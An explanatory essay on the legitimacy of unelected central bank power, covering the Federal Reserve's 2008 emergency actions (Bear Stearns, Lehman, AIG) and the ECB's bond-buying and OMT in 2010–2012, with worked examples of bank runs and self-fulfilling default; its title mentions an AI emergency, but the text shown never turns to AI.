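# Central banks' emergency actions, the legitimacy of unelected power, and what they suggest for an AI emergency

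## What central banks may do, and what could make their power legitimate

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money and steers its interest rates. Congress founded the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, in 1913 after a series of financial panics (WDIY, *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job*, 2026). The European Central Bank (ECB) does the same work for the countries that share the euro. Voters elect no one at either bank. In the financial crisis of 2008 and the euro crisis of 2010 to 2012, their officials made emergency decisions that critics say went further than the law allowed. Some defenders say the decisions were legal, and others say the results justified them.

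In *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, Tucker (2020), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, identifies four large powers that central banks hold. Because a central bank creates money, it can tax without a vote. If unexpected inflation raises prices by 10 percent, a saver who lent 100 gets back money that buys only what about 91 bought before, and the borrower, often the government, gains the difference. A central bank that lends in a panic can decide which firms survive. By choosing what to accept as security for its loans, it also steers credit towards some borrowers and away from others. Where it supervises banks, it in effect writes law for them. A central bank's mandate is the set of aims, powers and limits that a statute or treaty gives it.

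### Why legislatures let go of the interest rate

Wilkins (2026), in *Central Bank Independence*, defines independence narrowly as operational freedom, meaning that the bank may use tools that have a basis in law to pursue an aim that others have publicly set, and must answer for how it does so. In practice, the line between choosing the tools and choosing the aim is less clear. The Fed picked its own inflation target, and Tucker complains that it discussed the choice privately with members of Congress when it should have consulted the public.

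The usual reason for granting this freedom is a problem of credible commitment. Suppose a government controls the interest rate itself and promises to hold inflation at 2 percent. Unions and firms believe the promise and sign two-year contracts with modest pay rises. As an election approaches, wages are already fixed, so a cut in interest rates would lift sales and hiring before the vote, while most of the extra inflation would come after it. Even if the government made its promise sincerely, it would now benefit more from breaking it than from keeping it.

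Unions and firms can anticipate this, so they build 5 percent into the next contracts. The government must then either let inflation rise to match or accept that employers will lay off workers they can no longer afford. The country ends up with higher inflation and no lasting gain in jobs. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and the classic statement of it is a 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. To remedy it, many legislatures gave control of interest rates to unelected officials whom the government cannot easily sack.

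Tucker points out that this remedy doesn't explain why the officials would keep the promise any better than the politicians did. He answers that central bankers will stick to the aim if they care more about the esteem of the public and their peers than about popularity or their next job. This works only in a society that still esteems people for doing their duty. He also makes a constitutional argument that relies little on economics. Parliaments won the right to approve taxes, but a president or prime minister who could create money could bypass them by using it to pay the government's bills. On this view, keeping that power from the executive protects the elected legislature, which can still rewrite or withdraw the central bank's mandate.

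Legal protection against dismissal strengthens a central bank's independence, though how much it does so in the United States is unsettled. Fed governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only for cause. Donald Trump, who had repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, tried to fire one of them, Lisa Cook, over an allegation of mortgage fraud that she denies. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5-4 that she could stay while she contests the dismissal. *Supreme Court says Trump can't fire Fed governor* (Mueller, 2026) reports that the justices voted 6-3 on the same day to let presidents dismiss the heads of other independent agencies. The Fed kept its protection, but AP's *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means* (2026) notes that the Court gave little detail on what counts as cause. Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia University, told AP that the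 Fed's independence had survived but was weaker because the Fed now stood alone.

Legislatures have much less control over the ECB than over national central banks. Scharpf (2012) writes in *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity* that a national parliament can change the law governing its own central bank, whereas correcting the ECB's policy would require a treaty amendment ratified by every EU member state. Tucker also treats the ECB as an exception to his claim that central banks exist only as long as a legislature allows.

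### Lending in a panic

Central banks have a second job that fits this rationale poorly. They act as lender of last resort, lending to sound firms that cannot borrow elsewhere in a panic. A commercial bank takes deposits that customers may withdraw at any time and lends the money out for years. Suppose it owes depositors 100 and holds loans that will eventually bring in 110. The bank is sound, but if everyone wants their money today, it must sell the loans in a hurry, perhaps for 80, and it fails. The first depositors to withdraw are paid in full and the last may not be, so even a depositor who thinks the bank is healthy has reason to withdraw early. The central bank can stop this because it can create the money that depositors want. It lends to the bank against the loans, the rush to withdraw ends, and the bank repays later.

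Central banks need to act quickly because a run can bring down a bank in days, faster than most legislatures can pass a law, and an open debate about whether to rescue a particular bank would itself give depositors a reason to leave. They also need discretion, since somebody has to judge whether the loans really are worth 110. If they are worth 90, the bank is insolvent, and Tucker holds that a central bank should not lend to a firm that it knows, or ought to know, is insolvent. During a panic nobody can observe the true value, which may depend on whether the panic stops, so no legislature can write the answer into a statute beforehand.

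The argument about interest rates supports constraining policymakers, while the argument about panics supports leaving them free to act. Wilkins explains the same difference by what outsiders can check. Inflation is a published number, and a central bank that misses its target has to explain itself almost in real time. Success in preventing crises is harder to check because it often means a disaster did not happen. Emergency lending can also come close to fiscal policy, creating winners and losers and possibly costing taxpayers money. The standard case for independence is therefore much weaker for emergency lending than for interest-rate policy. Tucker nonetheless considers it unavoidable that one institution does both, because whoever can create money will end up as the lender of last resort.

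### Input, output and throughput

"Legitimacy" has two senses, and people switch between them when they argue about central banks. Power is legitimate in the normative sense if its holders are entitled to it, and in the sociological sense if people accept it. Polls directly measure only acceptance. Scharpf's later essay *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* reports that average trust in the EU fell from 57 to 33 percent between September 2007 and the end of 2012. That is good evidence that acceptance fell, but it doesn't show whether Europe's institutions deserved to lose it.

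Acceptance still matters for practical reasons. Governments constantly ask people to accept decisions that hurt them, and Scharpf argues that larger sacrifices need stronger justification if people are to comply without coercion. Tucker adds that every institution eventually fails badly, and that legitimacy holds the system together when that happens. A central bank that justified its power only by its good results would have no other justification after a bad one.

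Scharpf, a German political scientist, supplied the terms used in most of this debate. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation and representation, or, in Abraham Lincoln's phrase, government "by the people". The Fed gets some of it from Congress, which sets the Fed's aims in a statute that voters can press Congress to change. Output legitimacy comes from solving problems effectively for the common good, or government "for the people". A central bank earns it by keeping prices steady or stopping a bank run.

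Output legitimacy requires more than efficiency. Scharpf holds that rulers must serve the common interest in line with the community's own norms and values, and Steffek (2015) insists in *The output legitimacy of international organizations and the global public interest* that the idea has a democratic dimension which "effectiveness" leaves out. A central bank that ended a panic by quietly sacrificing one group of savers to another might be effective but still lack output legitimacy.

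Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, thought that this pair left out what happens between the vote and the result. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) adds throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of procedure: whether decision-makers work competently, answer to someone, publish what they do and listen to those affected. The ECB's regular hearings before the European Parliament are an example, but they also show how weak this kind of legitimacy can be. Schmidt notes in *European Emergency Politics and the Question of Legitimacy* (2022) that the ECB has to attend and explain itself but need not take the Parliament's advice.

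Scholars of the EU have often assumed that good results (output) can make up for a lack of public involvement (input), and that a policy that turns out badly is still legitimate if citizens voted for it. Independent central banks are commonly defended as a trade of this kind, in which voters give up their say over interest rates and get steadier prices in return. Scharpf thinks the ECB's legitimacy can rest only on output, because no elected body controls it even indirectly. The governments that created the ECB had their parliaments or voters ratify its mandate, but he thinks that consenting once, years ago, cannot replace the power to change course.

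In Schmidt's account, procedure is not part of this bargain. Better procedure cannot make up for failed results or for ignoring the voters. A central bank that caused a depression, for example, would get little credit for having published all its memos. But bad procedure can undo the legitimacy an institution has earned in other ways. Her examples include the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which had prepared the ground for the euro and for the EU's enlargement, but whose achievements were overshadowed by a scandal over nepotism and abusive contracts. One commissioner had hired her own dentist to do research on HIV.

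Scandals like this show that poor procedure can discredit good policy, but not how often it does. The claim that good procedure earns little reward is also mostly about what the public perceives and accepts. A person might still think, as a matter of right, that a fair hearing matters a great deal even when the outcome is bad. Steffek (2019), in *The limits of proceduralism*, is warier of the whole concept and links its popularity to a growing preoccupation with procedure among scholars of politics and administration.

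In an emergency, parliaments have no time to debate and officials decide behind closed doors. Schmidt notes that input and most of throughput are then missing almost by definition. Legitimacy therefore depends almost entirely on output, before anyone knows what the output will be.

### What "beyond its mandate" can mean

Nobody has time to authorise a central bank's actions during a panic, so its mandate, set by a law passed in calm times, ought to authorise them in advance. This is why accusing a central bank of exceeding its mandate is so serious. Critics who make this accusation can mean three different things.

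The mildest is *a new use of a clear power*. A statute might plainly let the central bank buy government bonds. For decades the bank buys small amounts to adjust short-term interest rates. Then it buys enormous amounts to push down long-term rates, a policy known as quantitative easing. Critics accept that the bank may buy bonds but object that the legislators who granted the power never pictured purchases on this scale. The remedy is political, since legislators can amend the statute if they dislike how the bank has used it.

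A more serious charge is that the central bank relied on *a contested reading of a vague power*. Tucker contrasts a rule, such as an inflation target of a stated percentage, with a standard, such as an instruction to maintain price stability over the medium to long term. Under a standard, competent lawyers can disagree about whether a given measure serves the aim. The central bank has to act on its own reading, and a court may rule years later on whether it was right. Legislators are partly responsible. Tucker thinks members of Congress have strong incentives to write vague mandates, which save them time and let them avoid blame.

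The most serious charge against a central bank is *action with no legal basis*, meaning that no reasonable reading of its mandate covers what it did. Lawyers call such an act ultra vires, or outside the powers of the body that took it. Anyone defending it must justify it by necessity or results rather than by law.

Much of the argument over 2008 and 2012 is about which of these descriptions fits a given decision. Schmidt reaches very different verdicts on two of the ECB's actions. She describes its bond-buying as a gradual reinterpretation of its mandate, which some German critics considered illegal and most European leaders tacitly accepted, but she places its secret letters demanding that national governments cut spending "completely outside the ECB's mandate".

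Staying inside the mandate does not guarantee legitimacy either. If Scharpf is even partly right about the ECB's first decade, officials can obey the law and still do serious harm to the people they serve. He argues that the ECB did exactly what its treaty required and kept prices stable across the euro area, but that its single interest rate had to serve very different economies. By his account, the rate was too high for Germany, which went through a long recession, and too low for Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy, where cheap credit fed property bubbles that burst after 2008. European policymakers mostly blamed national governments' deficits instead.

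## The Federal Reserve in 2008: what it did and what the law allowed

The Fed based most of its disputed decisions in 2008 on Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. This paragraph, which Congress added in 1932, let the Fed lend in an emergency to any "individual, partnership, or corporation", including firms that ordinarily had no right to borrow from it.

In 2008, the paragraph set four tests for a loan. At least five members of the Fed's Board of Governors had to vote for it, and they had to find that circumstances were "unusual and exigent", a phrase the statute left undefined. The regional Reserve Bank making the loan, which for Wall Street firms was the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), had to obtain evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit elsewhere. The borrower also had to pledge assets as collateral that secured the loan "to the satisfaction"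 of the Reserve Bank. The statute did not cap the amount or require the borrower to be solvent.

The Fed had hardly used this power before 2008. The Congressional Research Service report *Federal Reserve*, updated in 2020, counts 123 loans to businesses between 1932 and 1936, worth $1.5 million in all, and then no credit to nonbank firms until 2008. Congress broadened the clause in 1991 by dropping a limit on the kinds of collateral the Fed could take. A Minneapolis Fed timeline describes that amendment as allowing direct emergency loans to nonbank firms. After the September 2001 attacks, some observers suggested using the clause to lend to airlines, but the Fed made no such loans. A 2002 review quoted in the Congressional Research Service report noted that some people saw the clause as a harmless anachronism and others as "a ticking time bomb of political chicanery".

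### Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns was one of the largest American securities firms, with assets of about $399 billion. It financed much of this by borrowing overnight in the repo market, where a firm sells securities and promises to buy them back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. This is in effect a short loan with the securities as collateral. Bear had to renew or replace these loans every day. On the evening of Thursday 13 March 2008, its managers told the Fed that many of its lenders would refuse to renew on Friday and that the firm would probably have to file for bankruptcy.

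The Board had only five members at the time, and one was on his way back from Helsinki. The other four used a separate clause of the Act, which allows the available members to act unanimously if they find that a decision cannot wait. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report Pursuant to Section 129 of the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act*, the New York Fed then lent $12.9 billion to JPMorgan Chase, which passed the money on to Bear. The loan was backed by Bear securities worth $13.8 billion and was non-recourse, so if Bear failed to repay, the New York Fed could keep the securities but could not claim any shortfall from JPMorgan. The New York Fed got its money back on Monday with nearly $4 million in interest.

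The loan did not stop the run. By Sunday JPMorgan was the only serious bidder for Bear, and it would not take on a large block of hard-to-sell assets. All five governors voted that day to finance those assets, as a second Federal Reserve *Report Pursuant to Section 129* describes. The New York Fed set up a company, Maiden Lane LLC, to buy about $30 billion of Bear's mortgages and securities at the values Bear had put on them on 14 March. When the deal closed in June, the New York Fed lent the company $28.82 billion and JPMorgan lent it $1.15 billion (New York Fed, 2008). An investment manager, BlackRock, would sell the assets over several years. The proceeds would repay the New York Fed first and then JPMorgan, and the New York Fed would keep anything left over.

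JPMorgan's loan covered a little under 4 percent of the purchase price. If the assets lost more than that, the Fed would bear the rest, and if they rose in value, it would keep the gain. An ordinary lender gets back only what it lent plus interest, so the Fed's position was close to that of an owner. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson wrote to the New York Fed on 17 March, and Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* notes that people took the letter as a promise that the Treasury would cover any losses.

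### How the dealer facility worked

On the same Sunday, the Board created the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, which was open to all primary dealers, the large securities firms that trade government bonds with the Fed. The Congressional Research Service (2008) called it "a major departure from past policy" because firms outside the Federal Reserve System could routinely borrow from the Fed for the first time.

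Suppose a dealer owns mortgage bonds worth 100 and pays for them by borrowing 95 overnight from a money market fund. One morning the fund asks for its 95 back and refuses to lend again. No other lender steps in, so without help the dealer would have to sell the bonds in a falling market. Under the facility it does the following:

1. It offers the bonds to the New York Fed through its clearing bank, the bank that already handles its repo trades.
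2. The clearing bank values the bonds and deducts a margin for safety, say 7, which leaves 93 that the dealer can borrow.
3. The New York Fed lends 93 overnight, at the rate it charges sound commercial banks.
4. The dealer adds 2 of its own cash and repays the fund.
5. The next day it repays the New York Fed or borrows again. If it can do neither, the New York Fed can sell the bonds and claim any shortfall from the dealer.

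The dealer keeps its bonds, and other dealers avoid the fall in prices that a forced sale would cause. The money fund also has less reason to run because it knows the dealer can borrow elsewhere. This is traditional lending of last resort, except that the borrower is a securities firm.

### Lehman and AIG

In September the run reached Lehman Brothers, another large securities firm. In *Lehman the Lemon, or Lehman the Forsaken?*, the political scientist Philip Wallach describes the officials' early refusals to help as partly a bluff, meant to push Wall Street into arranging its own rescue. The heads of the leading banks met but did not agree on one. Paulson and the Fed then showed some willingness to support a purchase by the British bank Barclays, but British regulators insisted on a vote of Barclays' shareholders, and there was no time to hold one. The Fed made no loan to keep Lehman going,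 and the firm filed for bankruptcy on 15 September.

On Tuesday the Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion to American International Group (AIG), an insurer. AIG had promised to compensate other firms if certain mortgage securities failed, and it had to hand over more and more cash as those securities lost value. AIG pledged its assets as collateral for the loan, including its shares in its insurance companies. In return, the government took a 79.9 percent stake in AIG.

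The Fed then began supporting whole markets. By the end of November it had created four more broad facilities under section 13(3), for a total of six, and borrowers used five of them. One of the new facilities supported commercial paper, the short-term IOUs that large companies use to cover payroll and other bills. The New York Fed created a company and lent it money to buy the paper directly from the firms issuing it. Credit under section 13(3) peaked at $710 billion in November 2008, and borrowers eventually repaid all of it.

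### The four tests applied to the three firms

The table applies the statute as it stood in 2008 to the main decision on each firm.

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers | AIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 16 March: loan to Maiden Lane, in the end $28.82 billion, to buy Bear's assets | 14 September: no loan to keep the firm going | 16 September: credit of up to $85 billion, with a 79.9% stake for the government |
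| "Unusual and exigent" circumstances | The Board found that they existed | Hard to deny: the Board relied on such circumstances that day to widen its dealer facility | The Board found that they existed |
| Votes of five governors | All five voted in favour; on 14 March four had voted under the exception for urgent cases | The Board never voted on a rescue loan | The Board approved the credit |
| No adequate credit elsewhere | The Fed found that no private lender would finance the assets | The Wall Street group and Barclays had both failed to produce a rescue | Banks had tried to arrange a private loan and failed |
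| Security "to the satisfaction" of the Reserve Bank | The New York Fed accepted assets valued at about $30 billion, with JPMorgan taking the first losses | Disputed: officials say Lehman had too little collateral, and critics say it had enough | The New York Fed accepted a claim on AIG's assets |
| Main legal objection | The Fed used a power to lend in order to buy assets | The Fed could have lent and blamed the law for its refusal | The Fed used a power to lend in order to obtain ownership |

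Three of the four tests barely distinguish the firms. In a panic, circumstances are unusual nearly by definition, and a firm that could borrow elsewhere would not ask the Fed for a loan. The Board also read the credit test generously. To justify the dealer facility, it cited evidence in its minutes that dealers "might have difficulty obtaining necessary financing" (Swanson, *Fed Minutes Says Bear Stearns Actions, Primary Lending Facility Necessary*), a looser standard than being unable to obtain it.

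The statute left the remaining issue, the quality of the collateral, to the lender's own judgment. The Fed's standards could be quite relaxed. During the crisis, it accepted as collateral the main loan on the Crossroads Mall in Oklahoma City, and when payments on the loan stopped, the Fed foreclosed and became the mall's owner.

### Could the Fed have saved Lehman?

Fed officials said afterwards that they had no legal authority to rescue Lehman. In their view, the firm was deeply insolvent and its collateral could not secure a loan large enough to stop the run. If they were right, the law required one of the most damaging decisions of the crisis.

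Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, disputes this in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018). He reconstructed Lehman's finances to estimate how much the firm would have needed to borrow if its short-term lenders had kept withdrawing their money, and how much collateral it could have pledged. He concluded that the collateral exceeded the need, so a secured loan could have kept Lehman open while it looked for a buyer or wound down its business. Ball also found no sign that officials had examined whether Lehman's collateral was adequate before they refused to lend.

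Ball's estimate depends on what Lehman's assets were worth in a week when hardly anyone would buy them, so the Fed's defenders can reasonably question it. His evidence that the Fed did not analyze the collateral is harder to rebut. The statute required the New York Fed to be satisfied with the security, and a lender that has not examined the collateral can hardly cite it as the reason for refusing to lend. *The New York Times* also reported that some New York Fed staff were ready to vouch for the quality of Lehman's assets but that their view never reached the decision-makers.

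Legal scholars disagree about whether the statute could have prevented a Lehman rescue. Peter Conti-Brown, a historian of the Fed, calls the officials' explanation "pure spin". He argues in *Why the Fed's Assertion that a Lehman Bailout Would Have Been Illegal is Wrong*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, that Congress deliberately gave the Fed broad discretion over who could borrow and against what. He adds that in a panic a firm's solvency can depend on what the central bank decides, so whether the collateral is good enough is a matter of judgement. He thinks the real limits come from how the statute divides power. Five governors must declare the emergency, and the Reserve Bank, a separate body, must accept the security for the loan to be legal.

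Wallach first took Conti-Brown to mean that the Fed could lend even if it never expected to be repaid, which would let it spend public money without Congress. Conti-Brown replied that a Reserve Bank that didn't expect repayment could not be "satisfied" in any normal sense. In *The Fed's Discretionary Judgment, or the Discretionary Fed?*, Wallach accepts the correction and narrows the disagreement. Both think the Reserve Bank must judge the collateral for itself. Wallach insists that it must do so in good faith and that the law forbids a loan it expects to lose money on, though he concedes that no court was likely to enforce this.

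The remaining disagreement is mostly about a question of fact, whether the New York Fed honestly concluded that Lehman's collateral was inadequate. If it did, a loan would have been unlawful on Wallach's reading, and apparently on Conti-Brown's too. If it never reached that conclusion, the statute did not stop it from lending. Wallach doubts that officials acted in bad faith but leaves the question to historians. Ball's evidence points the other way, at least on whether the collateral decided the matter.

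Wallach's broader claim holds up better. He argues that officials weighed both the law and the Fed's standing with the public, and that saving Lehman would have stretched their powers further than that standing allowed. The Fed had already been heavily criticized over Bear Stearns. Two days after refusing to rescue Lehman, it stretched its powers for AIG. Fed officials considered AIG's collateral better, and Lehman's collapse had made the danger much clearer. The statute had not changed in between, which suggests that it was at most one influence among several. Conti-Brown doesn't think the refusal was obviously a mistake given what officials knew then, but he objects to their presenting a choice as a legal necessity.

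The claim that the Fed had no authority to save Lehman also invites criticism of the officials who make it. Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again…* argues that a central bank that cannot support a firm whose failure would endanger the whole system has to make sure that somebody closes the firm down in time. On that view, if officials really lacked the power to save Lehman in September, they had already failed badly in the months before. Money and Banking's commentary is less critical, arguing that by that stage neither policymakers nor the courts had a way to quickly wind up an insolvent firm of Lehman's size and complexity.

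Legal theorists Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue, according to The New Rambler's *Review of To the Edge*, that nobody can write laws that constrain the executive in an emergency, that it would be unwise to try, and that elections are the better check. The choices of September 2008 give their argument a good deal of support. But it fits the Fed poorly, because voters can remove a president but have no direct way to remove the Fed's governors.

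### Volcker's edge and Wallach's "adhocracy"

In April 2008 Paul Volcker, who had chaired the Fed from 1979 to 1987, gave the best-known verdict on the Bear Stearns rescue. He said the Fed had gone "to the very edge of its lawful and implied powers" and beyond long-established principles and practices of central banking. Wallach placed the passage at the front of his book (Brookings, 2015). Volcker did not say that the Fed had broken the law. He spoke five months before the AIG loan, so his remark does not cover it.

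In *When We Fought the Law, and the Law…Went Quietly*, Wallach calls the government's handling of the crisis "adhocracy", meaning repeated improvisation in which government lawyers found creative readings of old statutes to support one new policy after another. In Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis*, he blames a persistent failure to set out clear principles for the response. He finds this failure understandable in March 2008, when the collapse of Bear Stearns left officials a few days to act, but harder to excuse in September, after they had had six months to say which firms they would rescue and on what terms, or to ask Congress for clearer powers.

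Wallach's most extreme example comes from the Treasury. On the Monday and Tuesday after Lehman's failure, investors asked to withdraw almost $40 billion from one money market fund that held Lehman's debt, and the panic threatened to spread to other funds. The Treasury pledged $50 billion to guarantee such funds, using money that Congress had set aside in 1934 to stabilise the dollar's exchange rate. Its lawyers reasoned that a collapse of the American economy would affect the dollar. Robert Hoyt, then the Treasury's general counsel, later conceded that this was "a bit of a legal stretch". The run stopped, and Wallach found almost no criticism of the guarantee.

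In the *Introduction* (Brookings, 2016) to his book, he contrasts this silence with the fury of March 2009, when the government let AIG pay employee bonuses because it believed the contracts were legally binding. He concludes that legality is neither necessary nor sufficient for the public to accept a crisis measure. That conclusion leaves open which measures deserved acceptance.

### Where the Fed's actions fall

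The dealer facility and the bridge loan to Bear Stearns look like new uses of a clear power. The statute allowed loans to any corporation, and the New York Fed took collateral in both cases. Such firms had never borrowed this way before, but that is an objection based on custom rather than law. The $85 billion loan to AIG was probably also a new use of the same clear power, leaving aside the ownership stake, although Wallach calls it "legally awkward". In *Emergency Tools to Contain a Financial Crisis*, Walker (2016) also treats the Bear and AIG rescues as emergency lending under section 13(3). In 2010 Congress took away the power to lend to a single firm, and Walker wants it restored for solvent firms with good collateral.

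Maiden Lane rested on a contested reading of section 13(3). On paper, the New York Fed made a secured loan to a corporation, as the statute allowed. But the Fed had created the borrower itself, and the finding that no other credit was available was about Bear Stearns, not Maiden Lane. The loan was also meant to fund asset purchases, while section 13(3) mentioned only lending. A Cato Institute critique goes further and finds "no apparent legal authority" for Maiden Lane or for the two similar companies that later bought assets connected with AIG. The commercial paper facility raises the same question, because the Fed again lent to its own company so that the company could buy assets. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the restrictions in section 13(3) were weaker than they looked.

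The 79.9 percent stake in AIG came closest to lacking any legal basis. Section 13(3) did not mention taking shares in a borrower. Defenders say the stake was part of the price of a very risky loan, much as a private lender might demand shares from a desperate company. Critics answer that the power to lend against collateral does not include the power to take over the borrower. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder, later sued on that ground.

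The Fed's refusal to lend to Lehman does not fit any of the three descriptions, because the Fed cannot have exceeded its mandate by declining to lend. Conti-Brown's complaint is that officials, by saying the law barred them from lending, made it harder for the public to hold them responsible for a choice the law had left to them.

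## The European Central Bank from 2010 to 2012: bond purchases, letters to governments and "whatever it takes"

In early 2010 the ECB managed the currency of sixteen countries, each with its own taxes and debts. Unlike the Fed, it had no single national government behind it and no single legislature that could rewrite its statute.

### The treaty limits and the missing treasury

The EU treaty makes price stability the ECB's first aim and lets it support other goals, such as growth, only if this does not endanger stable prices. Article 123 forbids monetary financing, which means creating money to fund a government, and specifically rules out buying bonds directly from one. Under Article 125, the no-bail-out clause, no member state is liable for another's debts. The treaty also protects the ECB's independence by forbidding it to take instructions from governments.

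Despite the ban on monetary financing, Article 18 of the ECB's statute allows it to buy and sell securities in the market. It can't buy a new bond from the Spanish treasury, but it can buy the same bond a week later from an investor. If investors were certain that the ECB would buy every bond from them, though, they would be little more than middlemen. In its *Statement to the Federal Constitutional Court* (2012), the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, accepts market purchases in principle but not as a way round the ban.

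The same statement explains the purpose of the limits. A government that expects help from its central bank will tend to borrow first and put off hard choices. Without that prospect, investors should charge it more as its debts grow, and the higher rate should push it to borrow less. The Bundesbank concedes that this did not work. Governments took too little notice of the EU's budget rules, and before 2010 investors charged the weaker states far too little for the risk.

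Once the panic began, the limits became hard to keep. A country that borrows in its own currency need never run out of money to repay its debts, because its central bank can create more, at the risk of inflation. Italy had borrowed in euros, which it could not create. Jacobin's *Dear Prime Minister* (2018) argues that if Italy had had its own currency, its central bank would have ended the speculation by buying government bonds. Only the ECB could do this for Italy, and it had no common treasury behind it. The lack of a treasury made the ECB's help more necessary but also harder to justify. The Fed's losses on American government bonds fall on the taxpayers of one country, whereas taxpayers in Germany, Finland and Slovakia would share any ECB losses on Italian bonds, though none of them had voted for Italy's budget.

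### How fear of default can cause a default

Suppose a government has to repay 100 today and borrows the full amount for a year to do so. Next year it can raise at most 106. If investors trust the government, they charge 2 percent interest, so it owes 102 and pays.

Now suppose investors see a one-in-ten chance of default, in which case they would recover only 50. To earn 102 on average, they need about 107.8 if the government pays in full (0.9 × 107.8 + 0.1 × 50 is about 102). But the government can't raise 107.8. Investors see that it would certainly default at that rate, and that a higher rate would only make things worse. They refuse to lend, and the government defaults today, although its taxes and spending haven't changed.

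Both trust and fear are self-fulfilling here. In the *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)* of 6 September 2012 (Draghi and Constâncio, 2012), ECB president Mario Draghi called the fearful outcome a "bad equilibrium".

A central bank can break the loop with a promise. Suppose it offers to buy as many bonds as investors want to sell, at a price equivalent to 3 percent interest. Even if every other lender pulls out, the government will owe 103, which it can pay. Investors who understand this have no reason to pull out, so the rate falls back towards 2 percent and the central bank may never have to buy any bonds. The promise can fail if the purchases are capped. If the central bank would buy only 30, the government would owe 30.9 on that part and about 75.4 on the other 70. The total, 106.3, is still more than it can raise.

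The promise costs the central bank little only if the government could pay its debts in calm times. If the government can raise no more than 101, it will default even at an interest rate of 2 percent, and the central bank will lose money. Nobody can observe during a panic whether the true figure is 106 or 101, just as nobody could observe the true value of Lehman's assets in 2008.

Real governments have more time than this example allows, because only part of their debt falls due each year. If a country owes 120 percent of its annual output and refinances 15 percent of that debt in a year, a rise of five percentage points in its interest rate costs it an extra 0.9 percent of output in the first year, which is painful but not immediately ruinous. Jens Weidmann, then president of the Bundesbank, made a similar point in a newspaper interview, saying that many euro countries had coped in the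 past with rates of 7 percent or more (Weidmann 2012, *There is no point in trying to dress up the facts*).

Investors in 2012 also feared that a country would leave the euro. If they saw a 10 percent chance that Spain would leave within a year and repay them in a new currency worth 30 percent less, they would want about three percentage points of extra interest.

### The first bond purchases

The ECB (2010) announced its first bond-buying scheme, the Securities Markets Programme, on 10 May 2010, during the Greek debt crisis. Its stated aim was to repair "dysfunctional" markets so that monetary policy would work again. The ECB sets one interest rate for the euro area, but a Spanish bank's borrowing costs also depend on how much the Spanish government pays to borrow, partly because the bank uses government bonds as collateral. If the government's borrowing costs jump, an ECB rate cut may not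 lower the rate a Spanish firm pays. Economists call the effect of the ECB's rate on firms' borrowing costs the transmission of monetary policy.

The ECB promised to "sterilise" the purchases, meaning it would withdraw as much money from the banking system as it had paid for the bonds. It usually did, though Högenauer and Howarth (2019), in *The democratic deficit and European Central Bank crisis monetary policies*, count five failures between October 2010 and May 2011. The ECB first bought Greek, Irish and Portuguese bonds, then added Italian and Spanish ones in August 2011. It held just under €210 billion of these bonds when it closed the programme in September 2012.

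Jean-Claude Trichet, ECB president until the autumn of 2011, insisted that the purchases were "temporary and limited" and that he was not trying to keep governments solvent. Högenauer and Howarth note that he had to say this for legal reasons. But the way panics work suggests that saying so also weakened the programme, since investors had good reason to ask what would happen when the buying stopped.

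The ECB also did not promise to share losses equally with private investors. Suppose a government owes 100 and can pay 60. If it treats all creditors alike, each gets back 60 percent. If the ECB holds 30 of the debt and is repaid in full, the other investors are owed 70 but share only the remaining 30, so they recover about 43 percent. Each ECB purchase could therefore make the remaining investors more nervous.

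The programme split the ECB's Governing Council, which consists of its executive board and the heads of the national central banks. Fontan (2015), in *The ECB*, attributes the resignations of Bundesbank president Axel Weber and executive board member Jürgen Stark to the programme.

The programme best fits one of the three meanings of "beyond its mandate", a contested reading of a vague power. The ECB's legal act relied on its explicit power to buy and sell "marketable instruments", but critics disputed the purpose of the purchases. Högenauer and Howarth argue that the ECB had in effect become a lender of last resort to governments, and that by buying Italian and Spanish bonds it helped two states that had not accepted an official reform programme in return. The ECB replied that it was only repairing the transmission of monetary policy. The treaty does not settle the dispute because it does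 not define "monetary policy", a term that even the Bundesbank admits is too loose.

### "Within our mandate"

In July 2012 Spain paid a record 7.6 percent on ten-year bonds, according to EUobserver. On 26 July, Draghi told investors in London that "within our mandate" the ECB was "ready to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro", and that this would be enough.

Draghi stated the legal limit before making the promise, then explained why he thought the promise respected it. In *Verbatim of the remarks made by Mario Draghi*, Draghi (2012) argued that some of the extra interest governments were paying reflected fear that the euro would break up. He said this extra interest fell within the ECB's mandate to the extent that it stopped the bank's policy from reaching the economy. No court had yet examined this interpretation of the treaty, and he gave it to an audience of investors before the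 ECB had a programme to go with it.

The ECB then published *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012) on 6 September. Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT) differed from the earlier programme in nearly every respect that had worried investors or critics.

| | Securities Markets Programme, 2010 | OMT, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | "Temporary and limited" | No limit set in advance |
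| Conditions | The ECB "took note" of governments' promises to cut deficits | The country must enter, and comply with, a programme of the euro governments' rescue fund |
| Bonds | No focus on short maturities | Mainly those with one to three years left to run |
| If the government defaults | No promise to share losses equally | The ECB accepts the same treatment as other creditors |
| Disclosure | Weekly totals | Weekly totals, with a monthly breakdown by country |

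Draghi said the ECB chose short maturities because they were close to the interest rates it already steered. Under the programme, he said, the central bank would remove unfounded fear and the government would correct the policies that had got the country into trouble. The ECB has never bought a bond under the OMT, yet the rate Spain paid at its ten-year auctions fell by about a percentage point within weeks.

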